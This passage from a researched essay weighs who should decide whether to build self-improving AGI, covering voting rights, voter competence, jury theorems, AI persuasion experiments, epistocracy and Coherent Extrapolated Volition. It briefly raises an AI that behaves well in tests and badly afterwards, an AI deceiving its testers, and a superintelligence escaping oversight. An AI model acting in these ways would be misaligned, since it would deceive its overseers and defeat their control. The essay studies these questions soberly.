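Staged approval deals with irreversibility more directly. Voters or their representatives could permit research without permitting a large training run, and permit training without permitting release. Each permission would expire unless they renewed it, so people who lost one vote could still win the next. This works only while someone can still stop the system. Rost notes that legislatures can safely delegate power to central banks and regulators because they can monitor these bodies and take the power back. Legislatures could not count on doing this with a superintelligence that understood them far better than they understood it. The last useful vote therefore has to come before a system reaches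 that level, and its developers may not know how close it is.

### What a majority may not approve

Majorities have often approved the oppression of minorities. In the 1950s, many voters would probably have supported using a superintelligence to "cure" homosexuality. A majority could also vote to build AGI on terms that give most citizens the benefits and leave an unpopular group under permanent surveillance.

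The standard reply is that rights limit what a majority may decide, and Pasquino (2011) observes in *The Nature and Limits of the Majority Principle* that most European countries have constitutional courts. In Christiano's view, a majority has authority because equal voting treats people as equals, so it loses that authority when it knowingly violates the core of their democratic or liberal rights. He imagines a legislature that bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. Christiano thinks the wishes of millions count for nothing in this case, though they might outweigh such a small wrong if every democratic decision carried some weight.

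He also denies that the danger of majority oppression is a reason to give power to an even smaller group. He reports that robust democracies protect basic rights significantly better than authoritarian states do. This is a fair answer to builders who distrust the public. But he recognises that a minority that loses every vote has a serious complaint, even if nobody intends to oppress it. He suggests giving such groups partial self-government or strong rights of consultation. Partial self-government would not protect them from AGI, because a self-governing province would not be spared if AGI caused human extinction.

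Rights may give too much protection to people who lose the vote. A constitutional right not to face a grave risk without agreeing to it would bring back the individual veto, because one person's refusal could block AGI even after a majority had voted to build it. The right to life does not similarly prevent a majority from forbidding AGI, though patients hoping for a cure might claim that it does.

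Companies might also argue that a ban violates their rights by taking their property. *When Should the Majority Rule?* warns that limits on majorities can subvert democracy as well as protect it, and recommends a small number of strong limits. A right to train any model one can afford is not a good candidate for such a limit, unlike the right to vote or to speak freely.

### Which majority?

Americans are about 4% of humanity, so a bare majority of them is about 2%. But not all Americans vote. About 155 million did in the 2024 presidential election, and a bare majority of those voters is less than 1% of the world's population. If a national vote is legitimate because it treats everyone at risk as an equal, it is hard to see why it should leave out people in other countries.

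In a chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (Fung and Gray, 2024), Robert Goodin discusses the usual reason for having people who live near each other decide things together. They used to have more frequent, more certain, deeper and more varied dealings with each other than with anyone else, and distance mattered only because of those dealings. He argues that since actions in one country now regularly affect people far away, the right to vote should extend to them. The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whom a decision significantly affects, and it descends from a maxim of Roman law, "what touches all must be approved by all".

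The rival all-subjected principle gives a vote only to those who must obey the law. An American law permitting AGI would place no duties on a farmer in Pakistan, so on this principle he gets no vote, even though the project might kill him. The principle seems to leave out what matters most to him. It is also less favourable to national electorates than it looks, because states apply some of their laws, such as those against counterfeiting and terrorism, to foreigners abroad. If the United States banned AGI development worldwide, foreigners would have a claim to vote on the ban. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that even the best version of the all-subjected principle needs the all-affected principle to supplement it.

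Critics of the all-affected principle say that it includes too many people. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that only Goodin's expansive reading is coherent, but that on this reading the principle cannot draw boundaries between electorates, which was its original purpose. This is a serious problem for a law on parking but matters much less for self-improving AGI, which might affect everyone.

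If people are entitled to a vote because a decision affects their interests, it is unclear whether their votes should be equal. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby consider giving more weight to those whom a decision affects more. For AGI, this could mean extra votes for the dying, or for the young, who have the most years to lose. Goodin defends one vote each by arguing that people's stakes even out when their representatives decide many different matters. That would not happen in a single referendum on AGI.

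He would create a higher tier of government, elected by everyone affected, to deal only with matters that cross borders. Christiano also hopes for a global political community eventually, but he thinks it would be deeply unwise to undermine existing democracies for a speculative gain. For now, he would have foreigners influence American decisions through fair negotiation between governments that represent their people. This is more practical than a world referendum, but many people live under governments they cannot vote out, and a treaty signed by those governments would not show that their people approved.

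Even a world referendum would exclude many of the people at risk. About 2.4 billion people are under 18. If only the other 5.8 billion could vote, a majority could be as few as 2.9 billion people, or 35% of humanity. Lowering the voting age would let teenagers vote, but not infants. Parents could cast extra votes for their children, though a sick parent might want AGI sooner than would be best for a healthy child.

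Future people cannot vote on whether to build AGI. Ekeli's *Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations* considers two ways to represent them. One, proposed by Andrew Dobson, gives them their own representatives. The other gives a minority of legislators special powers to protect them. For example, one-third of a legislature could force a referendum on any bill that might seriously harm later generations. A narrow majority of legislators could then no longer approve AGI by itself, although only living people would vote in the referendum.

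Representatives of future people would probably favour caution, because a ten-year delay would do little harm to someone born in 2200, while extinction would prevent anyone from being born then. If these representatives had votes in proportion to the number of people they spoke for, they would outvote everyone now alive. With only a few seats, they could argue for a delay but not impose one.

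## Would a majority decide well?

On Estlund's theory, a vote on self-improving AGI has authority only if voters are more likely than a coin toss to decide correctly. The 2011 LessWrong post's author was sure that they would decide badly and, in the thread under *Self-improving AGI*, cited polls in which about 40% of Americans believed in creationism and another 40% thought that God had guided evolution. Ten years earlier, the author added, almost 20% had believed that the sun orbits the Earth. The author thought that getting a majority would mean teaching rationality to 4.5 billion people, presumably because that is about half of the nearly 9 billion expected to be alive in 30 years.

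One commenter replied that beliefs are "extremely malleable", since almost everyone in the Soviet Union was an atheist and hardly anyone in Europe is a creationist. The author answered with Gallup figures showing that over 30 years, creationism in America had fallen only from 45% to 40%, while belief in natural selection without God had risen about five points to 15%. At that rate, belief in natural selection without God would take another 210 years to reach 50%. The Soviet example is also awkward, because a government that controls the schools and the press can change what people believe without making them better judges.

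Other replies were stronger. One commenter wrote that a vote comes after a debate, and that the film *Twelve Angry Men* shows how much a jury can change its mind if it talks a little longer. Another asked what believing that God guided evolution has to do with plans for a self-improving AI. The author replied that the belief shows how hard it is to change people's minds. That is fair, but people's refusal to change their minds about evolution is weak evidence that they would judge AI badly.

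The author's example of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, also suggests that a majority could decide well without 4.5 billion rational people. When critics claimed that the collider might destroy the world, most of the public was not worried. People did not understand the physics, the author wrote, but "enough eggheads" had reassured them. They reached the correct answer by trusting the right experts, which is much easier than mastering the subject. But the physicists largely agreed. A voter who wants to defer to experts on AGI must first choose between Hubinger, who puts the chance of extinction above 10%, and others who think it negligible.

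In 2026, Bolt put the objection more simply, arguing that voters would stop every advance out of fear. "Every" is probably too strong, given how quickly people took up chatbots. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* makes the same prediction about AGI, but as a complaint against the builders, saying that nobody voted for AGI, "nor would they if given the chance". So a defender and a critic of the companies both expect voters to refuse. A refusal would show that voters decide badly only if building AGI is the right choice, which the two sides disagree about.

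### What voters don't know

Surveys of political knowledge are better evidence of voter ignorance than belief in creationism is. The legal scholar Ilya Somin gives many American examples in *Democracy and Political Ignorance*. Weeks before the 2014 congressional elections, only 38% of Americans knew that the Democrats controlled the Senate. In May 2009, only 24% knew that "cap and trade", a major plan to combat global warming, was about the environment, while 46% thought it was about health care or Wall Street. Given these results, most Americans probably don't know much about how companies train AI.

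Somin thinks this ignorance is rational because one vote almost never changes the result, so a voter gains almost nothing by studying. In a vote on AGI, however, ignorance could be rational only for someone who cares very little about strangers. Suppose a voter has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding a national referendum, and the wrong result would bring a 10% chance of human extinction. If studying turns her wrong vote into a right one, it reduces her own risk of death by only one in 100 million. But 8.2 billion people face the same risk, so it also saves 82 lives on average.

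In *Ignorance, Yes. Rational, No* (Cato Unbound, 2013), the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman accepts that voters know little, but he denies that their ignorance is rational, meaning that they have decided learning isn't worth the trouble. Voters who had decided that would ignore information sent to them before a referendum on AGI, but voters who don't realise what they are missing might learn from it.

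The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that voters tend to make the same mistakes, so their errors add up instead of cancelling out, as they would if some voters overestimated a danger and others underestimated it. He tests this by comparing the public with experts. In one survey, 47% of non-economists called "too many immigrants" a major reason why the economy was not doing better, while 80% of economists said it was no reason at all. Differences in income, job security, gender and race explained only a little of the gap in beliefs between the two groups, and adjusting for party and ideology made it slightly bigger.

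Caplan also found the public too pessimistic about the economy and too worried about downsizing. If he is right, many people might vote against AGI to protect jobs, which he would probably call a mistake. Rejecting AGI could still be the correct decision because of the danger it poses.

His explanation is that false political beliefs do almost no harm to the people who hold them. Underestimating the harm from heavy drinking can ruin a person's life, but a person who rejects evolution will live much as he would have anyway. This partly answers the commenter who thought creationism irrelevant. A creationist may be sensible about his mortgage, but a mistaken vote on AGI would harm him as little as being wrong about evolution does, because his one vote would hardly affect the result.

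Caplan's test is hard to apply to AGI, because the experts don't agree on an answer that could serve as the standard. He also objects that irrational voters hurt other people as well as themselves. He asks whether you would push people who refused to jump off the Brooklyn Bridge if a majority said everyone had to. The objection applies at least as well to a company that builds AGI without a vote.

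The philosopher Jason Brennan doubts that debate before a vote would help. Brookings' *Rise of the Libertarian technocrats* describes his three types of citizen: apathetic and ignorant "hobbits", engaged but biased "hooligans", and "vulcans", who think scientifically about politics. In *Against democracy* (2016), he claims that deliberation tends to make people more irrational, biased and mean. Almost all the research he relies on is about the United States. Hooligans also need a team to support, so debate might go better on a question where the parties have not taken sides, although they might well do so during a referendum campaign.

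Somin wants to keep democracy, which he thinks avoids major disasters better than dictatorship does. But he wants governments to decide less and let people "vote with their feet", for example by moving to another state. People have a reason to learn before making such a choice, because it makes a real difference to them. This remedy would not work for a superintelligence, because nobody can move away from it.

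### The arithmetic of large groups

The main argument on the voters' side is mathematical. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published what scholars now call his jury theorem. It concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same probability p of choosing the correct answer, and the voters' errors are independent. If n is the number of voters and is odd, the probability that the majority is right is

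$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right, and the sum includes every k large enough to be a majority. For three experts who are each right 80% of the time, the sum is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 0.896. If p is above one half, the majority's reliability rises towards 100% as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to repeated tosses of a coin with a slight bias towards the truth.

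| Voters | Each voter is right | The majority is right |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 80% | 89.6% |
| 1,001 | 51% | 73.7% |
| 10,001 | 51% | 97.7% |
| 1,001 | 49% | 26.3% |
| 10,001 | 49% | 2.3% |

About 4,000 voters who are barely better than a coin can match the three experts, and national electorates are much larger than that. But if each voter has only a 49% chance of being right, a large group does far worse than a coin, and adding voters makes it worse. If people tend to make the same mistakes about AGI, as Caplan says they do about economics, the average voter's chance of being right could easily be below one half. Nobody can check, because nobody yet knows the right answer. The theorem is therefore a reason to trust a large electorate only for someone who already thinks the average voter is more likely to be right than wrong.

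The assumption that voters judge independently is even harder to defend. Even with a secret ballot, voters have read the same news and seen the same films, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the evidence they share points the right way 80% of the time, and each voter is then right with probability 60%. The other 20% of the time it is misleading, and each voter is right with probability 40%. On average, voters are right 56% of the time, and the majority of 10,001 independent voters with that accuracy would almost never be wrong. With shared evidence, the majority is right only about 80% of the time, even if millions vote, because most voters in a large electorate nearly always vote the way the evidence points.

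If three independent experts are each right 80% of the time, their majority would be right 89.6% of the time, which is better than that electorate. But experts share evidence too. If all three read the same company's safety report and reason about it in the same way, they are no better than one expert. An AI that behaved well in every test and badly afterwards would mislead both experts and voters.

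Imitation has a similar effect. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,001 voters copy a commentator who is right 60% of the time, while the rest decide independently and are right 51% of the time. The independent voters favour the right answer by only about 180 votes on average, so the 1,000 copied votes almost always settle the result. The majority's chance of being right drops from 98% to 60%.

### Does diversity beat ability?

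The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues in *Democratic Reason* that large, inclusive groups also reason well because their members look at a problem in different ways. One of her examples is *Twelve Angry Men*, the film mentioned in the LessWrong thread. One juror grew up in a slum and knows how people use a switchblade. Another notices marks on a witness's nose and realises that she wears glasses. None of the jurors could have found all the flaws in the prosecution's case alone.

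Landemore relies partly on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004, which people often summarise as "diversity trumps ability". For example, imagine four plans, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and two people who try to improve whichever plan they start with. Ann finds the best plan from anywhere except the plan worth 3, where she gets stuck. Bob turns the plan worth 3 into the best one, but he can't improve the plans worth 1 or 2. Ann averages 3.75 points over the four starting plans and Bob averages 2.75. Two people who think exactly like Ann still average 3.75, because they get stuck in the same place, but Ann and Bob together always reach 4.

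Hong and Page assume that everyone recognises a better plan when they see it, that nobody can find the best plan from every starting point, and that somebody can always improve a plan that is not yet the best. They prove that, under these assumptions, a randomly chosen group will outperform an equally large group of the best individuals if the pool of people and the groups are large enough.

In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that Hong and Page's theorem is trivial, since the proof makes the random group big enough to contain every kind of thinker it needs, while the "best" group consists of copies of one person. She also argued that the random group won in their computer simulations because of its randomness and not its diversity. In 2019 the philosopher Daniel Singer defended diversity as the explanation. That year he, Patrick Grim and others found that the result depends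 on the problem, and that the best individuals can win when similar solutions tend to have similar values.

Even if the theorem is sound, it is of limited use for a vote on AGI. Unlike jurors, who can see that a witness wears glasses, voters can't tell whether a safety plan works until somebody runs the system. They also can't improve a plan through a yes-or-no ballot. Diversity would be more useful before the vote, when people from outside the industry might think of dangers the engineers missed.

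In *Why Political Ignorance Undermines the Wisdom of the Many*, Somin (2016) grants that diversity can improve democratic decisions, but thinks no real democracy is likely to meet Landemore's conditions. He blames widespread ignorance and the size and complexity of modern government. The size of government, at least, would matter less in a vote on a single question.

### How likely is disaster, and what risk is worth taking?

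Condorcet's theorem applies only if the vote has a correct answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call this the main metaphysical assumption behind such results. Whether to build AGI depends partly on how likely it is to cause a disaster, which is a question of fact, and partly on what risk is worth taking, which is a question of value. A dying patient and a healthy parent could agree on the chance of extinction and still vote differently, without either being wrong about AI.

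Expertise helps with the question of fact. Someone who has trained large models knows better than most people how they fail and how much a successful test proves. But she can't use that knowledge to decide how long a dying stranger should wait for a safer system. Like everyone else, she knows what risk she would accept herself.

Some philosophers think that questions of value also have correct answers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that jury theorems could then apply to them. In that case, the relevant experts would be the people with the best moral judgement, and there is no particular reason to expect them to work at AI companies. If the question is only what risk most people will accept, a majority vote of everyone at risk gives the correct answer almost by definition. But people might vote differently if the ballot mentioned the possible deaths and not the possible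 cures.

The public could set the highest acceptable risk of disaster, and experts could judge whether a project falls below it. If voters chose 1%, nobody could build AGI at the 10% to 25% risk that Amodei has discussed. But another expert might estimate the risk at 0.1%, so whoever chose the experts would in effect make the decision, and builders would have an incentive to look for experts with low estimates. The public would also have to decide what counts as a disaster, and some people would include a comfortable world in which humans no longer govern themselves.

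Voter ignorance is therefore a good reason to give voters better estimates of the risk, but a much weaker reason to let experts decide how much risk everyone should take.

### Fourteen minutes with a chatbot

Voters might get their information about AGI from AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

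AI raised agreement by about 13 points relative to a control group. Random members of the public raised it by 4.7 points, the best performers from an earlier persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters by 8.3. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. The best could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for coaching that included practicing against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. They improved to 9.7 points but were still 4.1 behind the AI. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

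The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

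*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes related experiments by Lin and colleagues, who found that AI persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland with relevant facts and evidence. This is partly encouraging, because the 2011 author thought nobody could teach billions of people about AGI, but a chatbot could explain it to each of them and answer their questions. Whether they would then vote more wisely depends on whether the chatbot's claims were true.

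The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. Conversations in the last week of a campaign would therefore matter far more than conversations the year before. Suppose that 55% of voters oppose AGI and 45% support it. Supporters would win by converting slightly more than one opponent in eleven. If 48% of the opponents who talked to an AI changed sides, the AI would have to talk to only about a fifth of all opponents just before the vote. The share would probably have to be higher in practice, since the participants had volunteered to chat and some would have changed their answers anyway. The experiment also didn't include AGI as a topic.

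AI companies would have a large financial interest in the result, and they decide which positions their models argue for. If the law limited the speed and length of a campaign chatbot's replies, the chatbot might lose its advantage over a good debater, but it could still talk to millions of people at once. If a tenth of voters followed the same model's advice, they would be like voters who copy a single commentator, and one error in the model could decide the referendum.

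Restricting the vote to better-informed people might not help much. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. The participants were members of the public, though, and AI researchers might be harder to persuade about their own subject.

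## Would a more rational minority decide better?

If most voters know too little about AI to judge it, one remedy is to give more power to people who know more, which philosophers call epistocracy. In strict forms a few experts rule, and in milder forms everyone votes but the better informed get more votes. The competent-minority view applies this idea to a single decision.

The best-known mild version is plural voting. In *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill argued that everyone should have a voice, but not necessarily an equal one. He thought that when two people with a joint interest disagree and one has to give way, it is worse for the person with better judgement to yield. He admitted that nobody can tell which of two individuals is wiser, but he thought people could roughly tell which of two large groups is. He suggested extra votes for university graduates, for members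 of professions with an entrance examination, and for employers, bankers and merchants who had done their jobs successfully for about three years. Anyone, however poor, could earn the same votes by passing a voluntary examination.

Mill's one absolute limit was that the privileged voters must never outweigh everyone else combined. He thought people with complete power stop listening to arguments, so he wanted the educated to be "strong enough to make reason prevail, but not strong enough to prevail against reason". Suppose a million AI experts shared just under half of the votes in a world referendum, or nearly 5,800 each. If nine in ten of them supported building AGI, the proposal would pass with the support of only a little over a tenth of other adults. If the experts split evenly, their votes would cancel out and the public would decide.

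Under Mill's limit, experts could never build AGI against a united public, so plural voting doesn't support a laboratory that acts alone. Mill also applied the argument only to joint concerns. On matters of individual right, he thought people could follow their own opinion, however much wiser someone else was. If each person has a right not to face a grave risk without agreeing to it, experts cannot outvote them on whether to accept that risk.

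### A right to competent decisions

Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, goes further than Mill and would take the vote away from incompetent citizens. He imagines three juries that each convict a defendant. The first paid no attention to the trial, the second relied on bizarre conspiracy theories, and the third convicted the man for being a Muslim. The defendant has no duty to accept any of these verdicts, even if he is guilty. Brennan concludes that it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, through decisions made incompetently or by incompetent people. He calls this the competence principle.

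Part of his reason is that careless decisions expose others to undue risk. A doctor who chooses a drug by divination wrongs the patient, even if the drug turns out to be the right one. The decision to build AGI has much higher stakes, and the people at risk cannot opt out. If a defendant has a right to a competent jury, eight billion people seem to have a right to a competent decision about AGI.

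But the principle applies to builders as well as voters. Brennan says a jury cannot excuse one careless verdict by pointing to the cases it decided well. Likewise, an excellent safety record would not excuse a company's rushed launch.

The principle might disqualify everyone. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* argues that voters need more competence when a vote has more significant consequences. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so approving one may require more competence than anyone has. In that case nobody could rightly impose the risk on others, although a ban would also use force and need competent people behind it. The paper opposes restricting the vote, arguing that a restriction cannot guarantee a competent decision.

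### The biases that come with expertise

Estlund's objection that expertise gives nobody a right to rule seems to miss Brennan's argument. In a passage quoted in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a blog post recommending his article, Brennan describes the fallacy Estlund objects to as treating expertise as a sufficient reason for power. His own argument relies only on the claim that incompetence is a reason to lose power. Still, the remaining voters would rule over the people excluded, who might dispute the competence test. Brennan accepts that epistocracy seems to fail Estlund's requirement that it be acceptable to all qualified points of view. He claims only that it would be less unjust than letting everyone vote.

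In *Why Not Epistocracy*, Estlund explains why someone could reasonably dispute even a good test. He grants that a well-educated population would govern itself more wisely, but denies that the educated part of a population would necessarily govern the rest more wisely, because a harmful trait may be more common among the educated. If the people who sought education were more racist than others, for example, their racism might cancel out the benefit of their education.

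One could correct for known differences by choosing educated voters in the same proportions of race, class and gender as the whole population, and could add religion if somebody pointed out that it was still unbalanced. But it would be hard to test whether the chosen group contained more racists than average, and impossible to correct for a bias that nobody had thought of. Estlund imagines, for example, that highly educated people turn out to be more sexually frustrated and therefore govern with an irrational puritanism. He claims only that people can reasonably suspect such a bias, given the history of privileged groups, and on his theory that is enough to defeat the case for extra votes. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he makes the same reply to Caplan, who had adjusted his comparison of economists and the public for several known differences.

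This objection applies easily to AI researchers. People who think AGI is too dangerous to build are less likely to take a job building it, so those who know the most about building it may be unusually willing to take the risk, and a computer science exam would not reveal this.

The philosopher Thomas Mulligan replies that Estlund's objections would also rule out democracy and every other plausible form of government, because citizens can reasonably suspect the majority of hidden biases too. Estlund accepts part of this in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), where he agrees with Caplan that a majority bosses people just as a panel of experts would, and says only that some bosses are legitimate. He doesn't defend equal voting in his 2003 essay either, and he uses the same argument there against giving victims of injustice extra weight for their special insight. Equal voting does have the advantage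 that people can accept the result without first agreeing that somebody else is wiser.

*Estlund on Epistocracy* makes a more practical argument against expert rule. The available options may depend on who decides, so ordinary voters who choose the second-best of their options could still do better than experts who choose the best of theirs. A pause in AI development might be an example, because governments would probably find it easier to enforce a pause that voters had demanded than one that a committee of scientists had recommended.

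### Who would choose the wise?

Letting the most rational people decide would require a way to identify them. The 2011 LessWrong post conceded that voters would choose persuasive people instead, so only another elite could pick out the most rational. But it didn't say who would choose that elite. At present, the decision falls to whoever can pay for the computers and the staff.

Mill's examination would solve the problem only if everyone agreed on the answers. Examiners could fairly ask how companies train a language model, but they could not fairly mark a candidate's estimate of the risk of extinction, because nobody knows the correct answer. Hubinger would fail if they accepted only estimates below 1%, and everyone who thinks the danger is negligible would fail if they accepted only estimates above 10%.

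Ordinary citizens have the same trouble when they look for an expert to follow. *Authority and Expertise* argues that in a society with many different outlooks, citizens usually have either no reason to obey experts or reason to obey different ones, so no expert has authority over everyone. This seems right for AGI, since experts give opposite advice about it.

A better method is to choose people by the accuracy of their past predictions. Forecasting researchers ask thousands of people to predict events such as elections and price changes, and call the most accurate people superforecasters. Anyone can verify who did well, so nobody has to trust an examiner. However, success in predicting next year's elections is weak evidence of skill in predicting something that has never happened. Forecasts about whether AGI will cause human extinction also couldn't be scored if it did, because nobody would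 be alive to check them.

### Would rational people agree?

The 2011 author suggested that the most rational people should all reach the same decision, because they would share their premises and judge the probabilities soundly. In that case it would hardly matter which of them decided.

A 1976 theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann gives this some support. Suppose two perfectly rational people start with the same probabilities and then learn different things. If each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, their estimates must be equal.

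Rational people can start with different probabilities. Suppose Carla initially thinks there is a 2% chance that an advanced AI would turn on its makers, while Dev thinks there is a 50% chance. They learn that the AI has deceived its testers, which both consider five times as likely from an AI that would turn on its makers as from one that wouldn't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, each should multiply their odds by five. Carla's odds go from 1:49 to 5:49, or about 9%, and Dev's go from 1:1 to 5:1, or about 83%. Neither has made a mistake. More evidence would bring them closer together, but they might not agree until the AI had already caused a catastrophe.

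Rational people could also agree on the risk and still disagree about whether it is worth taking. If the claim is only about people who share all their starting assumptions and values, it is almost true by definition. It could also be dangerous, because a group that expected unanimity could expel any dissenter as irrational.

Well-informed people in 2026 disagree even about when AGI will arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey of the institute's panel in April and May. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. To count as AGI, an AI had to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

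Other forecasts give much shorter timelines. Anthropic co-founder Clark gave a roughly 60% chance that an AI would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (2026). Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, it would grow six- to eightfold in a year. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, however, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026).

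These forecasts concern different events, which explains some of the gap. But a government that expects AGI in 2050 rather than 2028 can spend two decades on safety research first.

The disagreement about extinction is at least as wide. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it if anyone builds superintelligence, Hubinger considers it a serious possibility, and LeCun has long dismissed such fears. A committee that included these four would be very well informed, but its decision would depend mostly on who the other members were.

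Expertise has not guaranteed accuracy either. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. High scores on benchmarks, or standard tests, can exaggerate how well a system does real work, so the experts may be less wrong than they look. If the Institute is right, though, a government that relied on the typical expert would have less time to prepare than it thought. Someone who underestimates the speed of progress can still be right about the risk of extinction.

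### What the builders stand to gain

Many of the people who know the most about AGI also have a personal interest in building it. Builders would die in an extinction like everyone else, which gives them a strong reason to be careful. But they might gain far more than other people if the project succeeded.

Suppose a person's present life is worth 1 to them, a successful AGI would raise this to 1 + g, and the risk of death is x. For a selfish person, the gamble is worthwhile if (1 − x)(1 + g) is more than 1, which means x must be less than g ÷ (1 + g). A nurse whose life would become 10% better should accept a risk of up to about 9%. A founder whose life would become twice as good, through wealth, power and a place in history, should accept up to 50%, so the two could agree about the risk and still make opposite decisions.

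Estlund makes a similar point about privileged groups in general. Their members need not be unusually selfish to favour any unusual interests they have, because ordinary motives will lead them to do so.

Personal interests are not only financial. A researcher who has worked on AI for twenty years may want to see it finished, or may find it painful to conclude that the work was a mistake. A researcher who is old or ill may hope that AI will lead to a cure. People who warn about AI can have interests too, since alarm can bring them donations, readers and influence.

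Courts deal with conflicts of interest by barring judges from cases in which they have a financial stake. A similar rule for AGI would exclude most of the people who have trained the largest models, and with them much of the knowledge that made a competent minority attractive. They could still give evidence to a panel without having a vote. The panel's members, like voters now, would then have to judge technical claims they could not easily check.

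### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a way for a small group to build a superintelligence without imposing the group's own values. The AI would work out what humanity would want under better conditions and then act on it. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

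The AI would first model each living person's mind in as much detail as it needed. It would then predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". The last condition requires the AI to predict how people would influence one another. The third condition matters because people disown some of their desires. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing, the AI should not count the killing as something Fred wants.

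Next, the AI would assess how reliable its predictions were. Yudkowsky lists three difficulties:

- A person's future wishes may be unpredictable, which he calls spread.
- Their wishes may contradict one another, which he calls muddle.
- Their wishes may be so far from their present views that they would need years of education to recognise them, or could not understand them at all, which he calls distance.

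The AI would then look for wishes on which people strongly agree. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60%. Preventing something would take less agreement than making it happen. If people's wishes diverged, the AI would leave the choice open for them, and if it found no coherent wishes, it would shut down safely. Yudkowsky was already revising some of these rules when he published the essay. He meant the procedure only as a starting point, which the AI would replace if it found that humanity would prefer something else.

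Yudkowsky's proposal would count everyone alive and give the programmers no extra weight. To test this rule, he asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda terrorists who were programming a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a mistake. He would want them to include the whole world, not just people who shared their faith, so he thought he should do the same. He also rejected a suggestion to give wiser and kinder people more weight, because programmers who chose the criteria for wisdom would, he wrote, be "taking over the world by proxy".

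Yudkowsky preferred this to an ordinary vote because people's decisions often conflict with what they would want if they understood the consequences. He expected the conflict to shrink as people became wiser, until their votes could replace the AI's predictions. His proposal therefore combines the two views. A small group decides to build the system and designs it, but everyone's predicted wishes determine what it does.

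Later discussion of the proposal shows how hard it would be to deny the builders a special role. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* considers what should happen if 90% of humanity, even after full reflection, would allow people to create artificial persons and enslave them. It suggests that the AI also predict the wishes of everyone who contributed to the project and give those predicted contributors a veto over the result. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* considers narrower versions, including one based on a single human's wishes.

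Even with equal weights, the method of combining people's wishes could give a few of them enormous power. In one method, representatives of different people's wishes bargain, and if they fail to agree, a lottery makes one of them dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out a flaw in this. Suppose 1% of people want everyone else to suffer, and this suffering would be 100 times as bad as a good world would be good. For the other 99%, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. They would rather accept a world worth nothing to them than risk the lottery, so the 1% could demand almost everything in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky accepted this objection in a 2023 note on Arbital.

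Arbital also says that nobody should try Coherent Extrapolated Volition with their first advanced AI, because it is too complicated to get right on the first attempt. It recommends starting with an AI that carries out a limited task. If that is right, the proposal cannot justify building the first self-improving AGI, the one people are arguing about now.

### A contract nobody made

In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) thought the proposal was better than the institute's earlier guidelines but still ignored politics. He thought a small institute was unlikely to finish before Google, IBM, Microsoft or the US Department of Defense. If it did, he expected the government to take over the project and threaten the researchers with prison. He said this had happened to George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who applied for a patent on an encryption device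 in 1977. Hibbard also doubted that the AI's predictions would converge on a single answer. If they didn't converge and the AI shut down, nothing would stop another group from building a different one.

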